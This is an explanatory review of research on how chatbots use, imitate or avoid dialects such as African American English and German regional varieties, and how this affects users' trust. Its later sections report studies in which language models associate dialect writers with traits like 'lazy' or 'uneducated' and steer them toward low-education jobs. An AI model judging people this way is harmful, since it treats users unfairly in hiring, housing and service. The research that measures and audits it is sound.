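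To reduce excess dialect, they added training pairs that ranked a moderate reply above one with dialect in every sentence, and pairs that ranked a standard reply higher for a user of standard English. The unwanted dialect almost disappeared, and the dialect density of the Singlish replies fell to 0.8 times that of the users' messages, but the AAE replies did not improve. Even when a user added "Please answer in Standard English", the model used a dialect feature about once every 150 words. The method had much less effect on a larger model, Qwen3-8B.

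A ratio of 1 may not be the right goal. Kou and colleagues did not have people answer the same requests, so there is no human ratio to aim for. They leave it to speakers to decide whether a model should reply in their variety.

### Which features should a model copy?

A model can match a user's dialect without copying every feature of it. Oh and colleagues, several of whom work at Amazon, asked linguists and other native speakers to decide which features a model should copy. Their project, DialectLLM, covers nine national varieties of English (American, Australian, British, Canadian, Indian, Irish, Nigerian, Philippine and Scottish), but not AAE.

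For each grammatical feature, the annotators compared a standard sentence with a version containing the feature and rated how common the feature is in their country, from 1 (never used) to 4 (required). They then said whether a model should use it. They rejected up to 90 percent of the eWAVE features, depending on the variety. All of them rated the filler "like" ("I am, like, really tired") as common but said a model should not use it.

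The 90 percent figure presumably includes features that the annotators thought nobody uses any more, since a model should avoid those too. Some of the other refusals have little to do with dialect. Speakers of standard American English also say "like" as a filler, and most of them would leave it out of written advice.

The annotators also rated differences in vocabulary and spelling, such as the Irish "hot press" for a linen closet. Oh and colleagues turned all the ratings into rules for rewriting conversations. A rule rated 4 always applies, one rated 3 applies 60 percent of the time, and one rated 2 applies 30 percent of the time. For example, the British annotator gave "ring" for "call" a 3 because both are natural in Britain. These percentages are convenient round numbers rather than rates from recorded speech, so text that follows them could use a feature too often or too rarely.

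Oh and colleagues then made two versions of each chatbot reply. One used the grammatical features that people in the country use, and the other used only those that the annotators had approved for models. Native speakers of six varieties compared 100 pairs each and chose the better reply for a model to give.

| Variety | Approved features preferred | No clear preference | All features preferred |
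|---|---|---|---|
| Irish | 99% | 0% | 1% |
| Nigerian | 91% | 1% | 8% |
| Philippine | 88% | 7% | 5% |
| Australian | 80% | 19% | 1% |
| Scottish | 74% | 22% | 4% |
| Indian | 53% | 41% | 6% |

On average, raters preferred the approved version in 81 percent of pairs and the fuller one in 4 percent. One Scottish rater wrote that a model should not copy "like", "ye" or "youse".

This is good evidence that people don't want a chatbot to use every feature they use themselves. It doesn't show how much dialect they do want, because nobody compared the approved version with a plain standard reply or one that changed only vocabulary and spelling. The fuller version was also easy to dislike. One Australian example recommends roadside restaurants as "your most best bet for, like, authentic, home-cooked meals", and a rater who rejects this may be objecting to the number of features rather than to Australian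 grammar.

The researchers also encouraged caution in their instructions. They told the annotators who judged the features that it was important for models to respond "in a grammatically correct manner", which many people take to mean standard grammar. In the separate comparison with an earlier method, they told raters that users may say things like "ain't got none" but that "the model generally should not". The comparison in the table followed a similar procedure, so its raters may have had the same advice. If so, their ratings partly reflect what the researchers told them.

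The verdict also comes from very few people. One linguist with experience of writing for language models decided for each of the American, Australian, British and Canadian varieties, and a majority of three annotators decided for each of the other five. Oh and colleagues asked them to judge general usage in their country, which is a sensible way to establish whether people say "youse". But whether users would like a chatbot to say it is a matter of taste, on which linguists have no special authority. Even an approved rule can produce odd sentences, such as "That there sounds like an exciting adventure!", which still begins the approved version of the Australian reply.

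A model that matches users automatically must also recognise their dialect. Oh and colleagues tested 17 models on identifying the variety in a conversation and on choosing the suitable reply from several candidates. The "suitable" reply was the one that followed the annotators' rules, so the second test doesn't measure what users prefer. The best models, from 2025, averaged about 70 percent on both tests. No model reached 40 percent for Canadian English. Claude Opus 4.1 identified it correctly 33 percent of the time and called it American 31 percent.

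Many Canadians would hardly notice that mistake, but a British user who orders red pants and receives trousers would, because "pants" means underwear in Britain. Training can reduce such errors, but the gains are smaller on real text. Fine-tuning Qwen3-8B on DialectLLM conversations raised its accuracy from about 30 to 90 percent on the shortest of them, and from 39 to 58 percent on natural text from six countries.

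### Replying in the standard

Replying in the standard avoids guesses about where users come from and bad imitations that could embarrass them. Nearly all users can read the standard, and many ask chatbots for help with job applications and other writing they will be judged on. In *Should AI Mimic People?* (2025), a study of Black Americans who use AI writing tools, a substantial number valued the tools for making them look more professional. The study also raises the concern that such tools tie the appearance of competence to standard English. Looking more professional still benefits a job applicant, even if an employer's prejudice makes it necessary.

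A model that replies in the standard language can still understand dialect, which is close to what many German dialect speakers say they want. In *What Do Dialect Speakers Want?*, Blaschke, Purschke and colleagues (2024) surveyed 327 speakers of German dialects and of Low German, a regional language, in autumn 2023. Seventy-one percent thought a virtual assistant that understood their dialect would be useful, and 48 percent thought so of one that answered in it. For chatbots, the figures were 52 and 34 percent.

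Some of the reluctance concerns writing. Just over half the respondents said their dialect was only spoken and not well suited to writing, 65 percent opposed a standard spelling for it, and 59 percent saw no use for a spellchecker. Some explained that they spell words to match their local pronunciation and would not want a program to change their spellings. A chatbot that writes dialect also has to choose spellings, which means favouring one town's pronunciation over another's.

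Other respondents worried that a machine would get their dialect wrong, so support for dialect replies might grow if the replies improved. Low German speakers were keener on chatbots that answer in dialect than other respondents from Germany and Austria were. Swiss respondents, who live where dialect has high prestige, were especially keen on assistants that understand it (87 percent).

The respondents were volunteers, and about a third were active in preserving their dialect, although excluding that third hardly changed the ranking of the technologies. Blaschke and colleagues also asked whether a tool would be useful, not whether respondents would use it themselves. Someone might think a Bavarian chatbot would help keep the dialect alive and still prefer to read answers in Standard German.

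Newer surveys also find that people want different languages for different purposes. In *What Do Indonesians Really Need from Language Technology?* (2025), respondents most often requested translation from regional languages into Indonesian, the national language, followed by the reverse. Priorities differed even among speakers of three Javanese dialects. In *Beyond Bilingual* (2026), 42 multilingual students, most of them from Curaçao or Aruba, mostly preferred the creole language Papiamentu with family and friends, Dutch at university and English with AI.

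The students may prefer English partly because AI has always worked better for them in English than in Papiamentu. If so, their preference is weak evidence of what they would choose if both worked equally well. Any survey about dialect replies has the same problem, because few respondents have ever used a chatbot that wrote their dialect well.

### Letting the user choose

Sandoval and colleagues asked 104 Black Americans what a language model should do in each of seven situations. The participants were familiar with AAE, and 81 had at least some college education. They could answer that the model should always use standard English, always use AAE, detect the user's variety and adapt to it, or offer a switch between the two. They could also say they had no preference as long as the system worked. The table shows how many chose each answer.

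| Situation | Always standard | Switch | Adapts to user | Always AAE | No preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| completing text messages | 22 | 34 | 34 | 7 | 7 |
| household assistant | 27 | 32 | 15 | 20 | 10 |
| personal assistant | 30 | 35 | 21 | 13 | 5 |
| professional assistant | 35 | 39 | 14 | 7 | 9 |
| teaching avatar | 40 | 36 | 12 | 8 | 8 |
| customer service chatbot | 43 | 22 | 16 | 12 | 11 |
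| completing emails | 72 | 21 | 3 | 5 | 3 |

In every situation, more than half chose either the standard or the switch. Automatic matching was much less popular, except for text messages, where it tied with the switch. Constant AAE had the most support for a household assistant, but only 20 people wanted it there.

At least 50 of the 104 participants changed their answer with the situation. The number who gave the same answer every time can't exceed the number who gave it in the situation where it was least popular. That limit is 22 people for the standard, 21 for the switch, and 5, 3 and 3 for the other three answers, which adds up to 54. A single policy for all situations would suit few participants.

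The largest contrast is between emails and text messages, although in both cases the model is finishing the user's own sentences. The recipient will take the words as the user's, so an unwanted "ain't" in an email to an employer could harm the user, while stiff standard English in a text to a cousin would sound wrong. The differences between assistants are smaller. Thirty-five people wanted a professional assistant to use only standard English and 30 wanted the same of a personal one, so a few different answers would erase the gap. Who will read the words, and under whose name, therefore describes the results better than "formal" or "casual" does.

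In the customer service scenario, the chatbot had greeted the user in AAE, and the question was whether it should continue. A company that opens in AAE must have either guessed that the customer is Black or chosen the dialect as a style for its brand. Participants who objected to this might accept AAE in a reply to a customer who had used it first.

A switch accommodates all these differences without requiring the model to guess anyone's race or region, but developers must still choose a default. The standard dialect seems safer in most of these situations, since an unwanted imitation is harder to ignore than an unwanted standard sentence. However, this default leaves the effort of switching to AAE speakers, who already find it tiring to adapt their speech to machines, according to research that Sandoval and colleagues cite. Saving each user's choice, and allowing different choices for texts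 and emails, would reduce this effort.

The switch also has to work both into and out of dialect, because a choice doesn't help users if the model doesn't follow it. The small model failed at this when it used dialect after a request for standard English, and GPT-4o failed when it kept returning to formal Arabic with an Egyptian user.

### Leaving the dialect to its speakers

Some people object to a machine using AAE even if they can turn the dialect off. Basoah, Chechelnitsky and colleagues, in *Not Like Us, Hunty* (2025), warn that models adapting to their users risk appropriating ways of speaking rooted in a minority's experience, such as AAE and queer slang. Among friends, a dialect can show that people share a background. A chatbot has no such background, so when it says "our culture", the claim is false even if the grammar is good. GPT used that phrase in one of the passages that offended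 an annotator.

Another objection is that developers train models on what AAE speakers have written and said, mostly without asking or paying them, and then charge for the result. Eberhardt and Freeman made a similar complaint about the rapper Iggy Azalea. Better training would not answer this objection and might make the problem worse, because a company can sell a convincing imitation more easily than a clumsy one.

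The risk of seeming to mock speakers is also a practical reason for a model to hold back from replying in their dialect. A person who tells a joke in African American English can see that listeners didn't like it and apologise, but a chatbot may repeat the same caricature in thousands of conversations before its developers hear of it.

A complete ban would go against what most of the surveyed speakers wanted, though. Anyone who thinks a model should never produce AAE would have chosen "always standard" in all seven situations, and at most 22 of the 104 could have done so. For text messages, 75 chose an answer that allowed AAE. A ban would also stop novelists from getting help with a character's dialogue, and AAE speakers from having their messages completed in their own dialect. Developers would have to decide which dialects are marginalised enough to ban, and a chatbot that wrote British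 English but refused AAE would reproduce the ranking of dialects that the ban was meant to oppose.

The objection is more persuasive when a company gives its chatbot a Black persona to attract customers than when a user asks for help with a text to a sister, because in the second case the dialect serves the user's ends rather than the company's. Who builds the system matters too. Sandoval and colleagues mention Black GPT, which its developer built with AAE in mind, as an example of technology that promotes the inclusion of Black Americans. Paying speakers and giving them a say in what a model may imitate would answer part of the complaint about profit, but it would not satisfy someone who thinks no machine should use the dialect.

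### A choice of accents

Google lets users choose a regional accent for Gemini's voice. *Regional voices are rolling out in the Gemini app* (Joshi, 2026) announced 66 new voices on 16 November 2026. They cover American, British and Indian English, Hindi, Brazilian Portuguese, Indonesian and Korean, according to *Google expands Gemini’s voice options with 66 new regional accents* (Keverenge, 2026). The British voices include Geordie (from Newcastle), Scouse (from Liverpool), Welsh and Multicultural London English. Google worked with native speakers to tune the pronunciation, pitch and rhythm, and aimed for voices that sound natural without exaggerating regional differences.

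In its announcement, Google invites users to choose a "local dialect", but the tuning that Keverenge describes concerns accent. Gemini also reads its written replies aloud in the chosen voice, and a Scouse voice can read "My brother is working" without changing a word. Using standard grammar with a regional accent avoids the risk of bad dialect grammar, and many people talk that way. It may sound less natural for Multicultural London English, whose speakers would rarely use that accent to read out a formally worded list of tips.

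Amazon's doorbell company, Ring, went further and included local slang in some of its Scottish greetings. Ring had a person record them, and it could check each of the handful of fixed phrases. Google can't check every sentence Gemini will produce, so it has good reason to be more cautious with grammar and slang.

Google has put more emphasis on understanding. In *AI for everyone in every language* (2026), James Manyika describes the aim of building models that understand languages "exactly as they are expressed". A model could do this and still reply to everyone in the standard language, as many of the German respondents would like.

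The new voices have no regional labels, according to Keverenge, and asking Gemini which accent it is using doesn't help, so a user from Newcastle has to find the Geordie voice by listening. Labels would make the choice easier, but each variety would need a name. Participants in the survey by Sandoval and colleagues disagreed about what to call AAE, with some preferring "Ebonics" or "slang". For written dialect, a request in the user's own words may therefore work better than a menu of labels, because the user can also specify who will read the text and how much dialect to use.

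## How does the handling of dialect affect users' trust and inclusion?

Liking a system, believing it, relying on it and being well served by it are different things, and research on dialect often measures only one or two of them. For example, a user who picks Gemini's Geordie voice presumably likes how it sounds, but may still doubt its answers, ignore its advice or get bad advice from it.

Basoah and colleagues define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable because one expects the other party to act beneficially. They measure reliance as the share of an assistant's suggestions that a person accepts. More reliance is not necessarily good. Suppose that 40 of an assistant's 100 suggestions are wrong and its users can't tell which. If a friendlier manner raises the share they accept from 70 to 80 percent, they will accept 32 wrong suggestions instead of 28. This matters especially for dialect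 speakers, because models tend to answer questions in dialect less accurately.

Two studies found something different from what many people expect, which is that a chatbot that talks like its users will win their trust. In *Finding A Voice*, Finch, Paek and colleagues (2025) point out that matching human professionals with clients of the same ethnicity can improve rapport and trust. Basoah and colleagues had also expected an assistant that used the participants' own variety to do better on every measure.

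### Questions about a video

Basoah and colleagues recruited 498 Black Americans who used AAE and 487 LGBTQ people who used queer slang. Each participant watched two short videos full of small details and answered ten difficult questions about each, such as what colour a woman's watch was. For one video an assistant offered suggestions in standard English, and for the other it used AAE or queer slang.

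The participants saw only the opening of each suggestion, such as "Of course, I think it's..." or "Fa sho, I feel like it's...". They chose whether to use the assistant's answer or work it out themselves. The researchers withheld the answers so that participants couldn't judge them by their plausibility. Both assistants were simulations that used prewritten phrases.

The table covers the 399 AAE speakers and 406 users of queer slang who recognised the variety the assistant was meant to use. The middle four rows give differences, measured in standard deviations, and a positive number favours the standard assistant. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference.

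| Measure | AAE speakers | Users of queer slang |
|---|---|---|
| suggestions accepted: standard, own variety | 72%, 68%* | 71%, 69% |
| trust | +0.19* | −0.03 |
| satisfaction | +0.20* | +0.07 |
| low frustration | +0.22* | +0.25* |
| feeling of connection | −0.06 | −0.23* |
| preferred the standard assistant | 70%* | 50% |

AAE speakers favoured the standard assistant, but how strongly depends on the measure. They accepted about 0.3 more suggestions from it per ten questions. Judging by the paper's p-value, the true difference could be anywhere from almost zero to about 0.7. The difference in trust is also small. A randomly chosen trust rating of the standard assistant would be higher than one of the other assistant only about 55 percent of the time.

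The preference looks much larger because participants had to pick one assistant, and a slight preference counted as much as a strong one. So the 70 percent figure doesn't mean that most AAE speakers distrusted the assistant that used AAE.

Trust and reliance were only weakly correlated (0.26 for the AAE assistant and 0.33 for the standard one), so differences in trust account for roughly 7 and 11 percent of the variation in reliance. Users of queer slang felt more connected to the assistant that used it, but they didn't trust it more and found it more frustrating. AAE speakers didn't feel noticeably more connected to the assistant that used AAE.

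Participants in this experiment had to decide whether to rely on an answer they couldn't see. They believed that they would gain points by accepting right answers, lose points by accepting wrong ones, and earn nothing by working out the answer themselves. That rule probably raised acceptance of both assistants. The results show which opening phrases made people more willing to accept an unseen answer, but not whether dialect makes users better or worse at spotting mistakes, which is what matters when a chatbot gives medical or legal advice.

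The phrases also used little of the dialect. "Fa sho, I feel like it's" and "A'ight, I'd say it's" suggest AAE through slang and spelling but have none of its distinctive grammar. GPT-4 wrote the phrases, and Basoah and colleagues kept only those that at least four out of five people judged to fit AAE best. This procedure selects the most recognisable phrases, which may not be the ones speakers find most natural.

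Some of the phrases also differ in tone. "I'm wit it, think it's..." apparently corresponds to "I'd be happy to help you with that, I believe it's...". The second explicitly offers help, so people might prefer it for its politeness.

### Chatbots as receptionists, teachers and companions

Finch and colleagues tested AAE in more realistic conversations. They took 100 ten-turn dialogues written by a language model, 20 each from customer service, shopping, healthcare, education and companionship. Llama-3.1-70B, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o rewrote the chatbot's turns in light, medium and heavy AAE. Twelve university students who had grown up around AAE and still used it often rated the results on five-point scales.

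The standard English version scored best on every quality, with large advantages in trustworthiness and in suitability for the chatbot's role. Scores for the AAE versions mostly fell as the amount of dialect rose. Still, the students generally rated the chatbots above the midpoint for trust, warmth and understanding, and found light and medium AAE about as inoffensive as the standard English version.

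The researchers then produced spoken versions of the conversations. A speech program imitated a voice from a CORAAL interview, and eight students compared it with a standard American voice. The African American voice did best with standard English wording, scoring higher than the standard voice in standard English on every quality. With light AAE wording, it still scored higher than the standard voice for warmth, similarity to the listener and how much the students would prefer to talk to it. Heavy AAE again did badly on most measures.

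AAE wording harmed the written chatbots, while an African American accent helped the spoken ones. The accent result is less certain because there were only eight listeners and each voice came from a clip of a single speaker, one from an interview and the other from an audiobook. The listeners may have preferred one person's voice or style of speaking rather than the accent.

It is still unclear whether the effect depends on the task. The main results average the five settings together, so they don't show whether AAE worked better for a companion than for a doctor. Participants in Basoah and colleagues' study commented on this. One would have preferred the standard assistant in a professional setting but accepted either for casual use, which resembles the preferences that Sandoval and colleagues recorded. But Basoah and colleagues tested only one task, answering factual questions, where a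 casual tone adds little.

Neither study tested a chatbot that matches its user's dialect. Finch and colleagues rewrote only the chatbot's turns, so it always spoke AAE to someone using standard English. Basoah and colleagues also asked all their questions in standard English. Pullum's shop workers would have switched to standard English in that situation. The students may therefore have given low suitability scores because AAE seemed out of place in reply to standard English, and they might have rated the same reply higher after a question in AAE.

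### Bad imitation, or dialect as such?

Basoah and colleagues conclude that AAE speakers preferred the standard English assistant mainly because the AAE assistant couldn't use the dialect naturally or respectfully. If so, a better imitation should restore trust. But the experiment compared only one kind of AAE with standard English, so it can't show whether speakers objected to how well the assistant used AAE or to its using AAE at all.

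The participants' comments support more than one explanation. Some complain about the imitation. The researchers tagged 17 comments as calling the AAE assistant unnatural, 13 unserious and 7 disrespectful. But far more comments praised the standard assistant for being easy to understand (78) or formal (58). More authentic AAE would not satisfy someone who wants a formal answer to a factual question.

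Prestige also influenced participants' views. One wrote that the standard assistant "sounds like an intelligent being" and that the AAE assistant didn't seem to know proper English. Participants might have judged a native speaker's AAE the same way, just as the AAE speakers in Bender's experiment rated women as less educated when "is" was missing.

Others had objections that improving the assistant's grammar would not address. One said it was hard to take the AAE assistant seriously without an actual Black person to talk to, and another disliked the idea that its programmer might not be Black.

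The researchers also tagged 44 comments on the AAE assistant as showing that it resonated with the participant, more than they tagged with any single complaint. One person wrote, "Her answers felt more like me talking."

In Finch and colleagues' study, the worst scores are more likely due to bad imitation. The heavy versions averaged more than three respellings per turn to suggest pronunciation, and the researchers think these made the dialect look exaggerated and offensive. They had also asked the models to write as a middle-aged African American woman, but raters noted that most of the output sounded like a young man. The heavy versions therefore did not simply contain more authentic AAE. The respellings may also explain why the voice did better than the text, since a voice can convey an accent without them.

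The rewriting could also change the tone. In one conversation, a woman asks a motel to find her husband's reservation. The standard chatbot begins "I'm sorry, ma'am", while the AAE version begins "Look here, I done checked and ain't seein' no reservation like that." The AAE version uses "done" correctly but drops the apology and the "ma'am". AAE speakers have plenty of ways to be polite, so a reader who trusts this version less may be reacting to its rudeness rather than to the dialect.

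No one has tested whether more authentic dialect would raise trust, and the evidence on written AAE gives little reason to assume it would. To test this, researchers could have AAE speakers answer questions that users had asked in AAE. Models would answer the same questions in both AAE and standard English, with the same facts and an equally polite tone. Researchers would tell participants that either a person or a chatbot had written each answer, regardless of who actually had.

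If participants trusted the speakers' own AAE more than both the models' AAE and standard English, authenticity would matter. If they trusted it less than standard English only when they thought a chatbot had written it, the cause would be their belief that a chatbot was using the dialect. If they trusted it less even when they thought a person had written it, the likelier causes would be the task or the prestige of standard English. The researchers would also need to include some wrong answers, to see whether participants accepted the right ones and rejected the wrong ones.

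### The work of being understood

Users can be happy with replies in the standard variety and still resent having to speak it themselves. Most of the evidence on this comes from research on speech recognition, the software that turns speech into text. *Should AI Mimic People?* summarises a 2024 study by Cunningham and colleagues in which participants described the "invisible labor" of changing how they spoke so that speech systems would understand them. Harrington and colleagues found that older Black adults using a voice assistant also had to adjust their natural speech, and likened this to code-switching, or switching between language varieties.

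*This Wasn't Made for Me* (Liang and Wassink, 2026) analysed responses from a larger survey of 215 people in four American communities: 86 in Atlanta, 61 on the Gulf Coast, 43 in Miami Beach and 25 in Tucson. Respondents included African Americans, French Creole speakers, people of Caribbean Hispanic background and Native Americans. Most felt that voice technology failed to consider their cultural background and that they constantly had to adjust to get it to work. They switched language varieties, pronounced words with exaggerated care and held back their annoyance.

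Many of them understood that developers had not designed the systems for people like them, but still took the failures as a sign of their own inadequacy. They also kept expecting the technology to work well and were very willing to help improve it. Liang and Wassink argue that accuracy measures don't capture the emotional harm of these failures.

The survey had no comparison group of standard speakers, who also get annoyed with voice assistants sometimes. But Liang and Wassink cite research by Koenecke and colleagues, who found that speech recognition from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft made more errors with African American speakers than with white ones. Other researchers they cite found that such systems often fail to recognise habitual "be", and losing that word can change what a sentence means.

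Continued use is a poor sign that users are satisfied. All of Liang and Wassink's participants used voice technology regularly, so their study leaves out people who had given up on it. Liang and Wassink cite a survey by Pospisil and colleagues in which about 76 percent of people who found the effort and worries excessive would never go back to voice assistants. A company that surveys only its current customers will therefore underestimate dissatisfaction.

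An assistant's usage records can mislead its developers. If speakers of African American English (AAE) learn to address the assistant in careful standard English, the records will contain standard requests that it handled correctly. The developers may conclude that the assistant works equally well for everyone, or that hardly anybody wants to speak AAE to it. To detect the burden on AAE speakers, they would have to count repeated and reworded requests, and test the assistant on the speech people use before they adapt.

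Writing tools do similar harm through their corrections. Black users in *Should AI Mimic People?* felt overpowered by intrusive suggestions, which weakened their sense of control over their own language and left them with fewer places to write privately. The study also warns that people who fear their writing is inadequate may come to depend on AI. They would then rely on the tool more because they trusted themselves less, even if their trust in the tool hadn't grown.

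### Writing a dialect and judging its speakers

A model that writes fluent dialect can still treat the dialect's speakers unfairly. A model trained on posts that mock AAE can learn contempt for its speakers along with the dialect's features, and learning to reproduce those features more accurately does not remove the contempt.

Valentin Hofmann and colleagues showed this kind of prejudice in 2024 by adapting the matched guise method from the 1960s. Originally, listeners rated recordings of one speaker using different accents or dialects, so that differences in the ratings reflected the listeners' attitudes. The researchers instead gave language models short texts in AAE and in standard English. They then asked the models to describe someone who would say each text, as UChicago News' *AI is biased against speakers of African American English, study finds* explains.

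Stanford HAI's *Covert Racism in AI* reports that language models associated speakers of African American English (AAE) with words such as "dirty", "stupid" and "lazy". The models showed little of this bias when prompts named African Americans directly, so a developer who tested only for open racism would have missed it.

The models included GPT-2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, all now old. GPT-4 also wrote the AAE phrases for Basoah and colleagues, and most of the people who checked those phrases recognised them as AAE. So the same model could produce recognisable AAE and associate its speakers with ugly stereotypes.

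The problem is not confined to race or to English. Bui, Holtermann and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects*, tested ten models, including GPT-5 Mini and Llama-3.1 70B. They took 350 Wikipedia articles in seven regional varieties, among them Bavarian and Low German, and paired each with a Standard German translation. In one task, the models assigned adjectives to either the dialect writer or the standard writer. The researchers scored the results with

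bias = d + s − 1

The bias score is d + s − 1, where d is the share of the dialect writer's adjectives that fit a stereotype of dialect speakers, such as "uneducated", and s is the share of the standard writer's adjectives that fit the opposite. If four of five adjectives for the dialect writer mean "uneducated" and four of five for the standard writer mean "educated", the score is 0.8 + 0.8 − 1 = 0.6. A score of 0 means no consistent association, and 1 is the maximum.

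All ten models showed significant bias against dialect writers. The models associated dialect speakers with unfriendliness, whereas Germans tend to think of them as friendly.

In a second task, the models made decisions, such as which of two writers to send to a job stall for psychiatrists and which to send to a stall for farmworkers. Llama-3.1 70B consistently gave dialect writers the jobs that require less education. Some of the other decisions are less troubling, such as recommending a house near open fields to a dialect writer, which could reflect where dialects are common. But a person's dialect is very weak evidence of their fitness to be a psychiatrist.

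The researchers also ran both tasks without dialect text, telling the model only that one person writes in a dialect such as Alemannic and the other in Standard German. The bias grew. Unfamiliar spelling can't explain this result, because the model saw no dialect text. Hofmann and colleagues found the reverse for race. Perhaps developers have trained models to avoid open insults to racial groups but have paid less attention to regional ones.

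The format of these tests may increase the bias. The German study made the models choose between two writers. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) had models rate AAE and standard versions of the same tweets, either separately or side by side, and found more bias in the side-by-side ratings. A tool that ranks job applicants against one another may therefore still be biased even if its model seems fair when rating one text at a time.

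A newer study tries to separate the effects of race and prestige. Chowdhury Mohammad Abdullah and Rita Orji of Dalhousie University wrote 260 groups of sentences, each group expressing the same meaning in Standard American English, AAE, Nigerian Standard English and Nigerian Pidgin. Dalhousie News' *Could the way you write affect how AI judges you?* (2026) reports that ten open-weight models judged the writers as possible tenants, neighbours and roommates, giving over half a million scores. The researchers measured how strongly the models linked each variety with words such as "reliable" or "shady", and found that different dialects drew different stereotypes.

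Earlier work mostly compared AAE with standard American English, which differ in both prestige and the race people associate with them. Nigerian Standard English is a prestigious variety whose speakers are mostly Black. If models gave lower scores only to AAE and Pidgin, prestige would be the likelier cause, whereas lower scores for all three would point to race or nationality. Orji says that any difference must come from the dialect because the meaning is the same. But rewriting a sentence in Pidgin can also make it more casual or less familiar to the model, so it would be useful to also test a casual version in standard English.

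Models that process speech directly can respond differently to the same words depending on the speaker's accent. In one set of tests, speakers with an Eastern European accent received polite but less helpful replies, particularly when the voice sounded female. Users who hear only their own polite reply cannot tell that other speakers got more help.

An AAE speaker can tell whether a chatbot's "be" sounds right, but can't see how a similar model scored their rental application. Only a comparison across many users or many matched texts would show whether dialect affected the score. Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke have built a framework for auditing whether chatbots perform equally well across dialects, which won an award at FAccT, a conference on fairness in computing (*Announcing Best Paper Awards*, 2025). Such an audit can find unequal service even in a chatbot that always replies in the standard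 dialect or one that writes excellent AAE.
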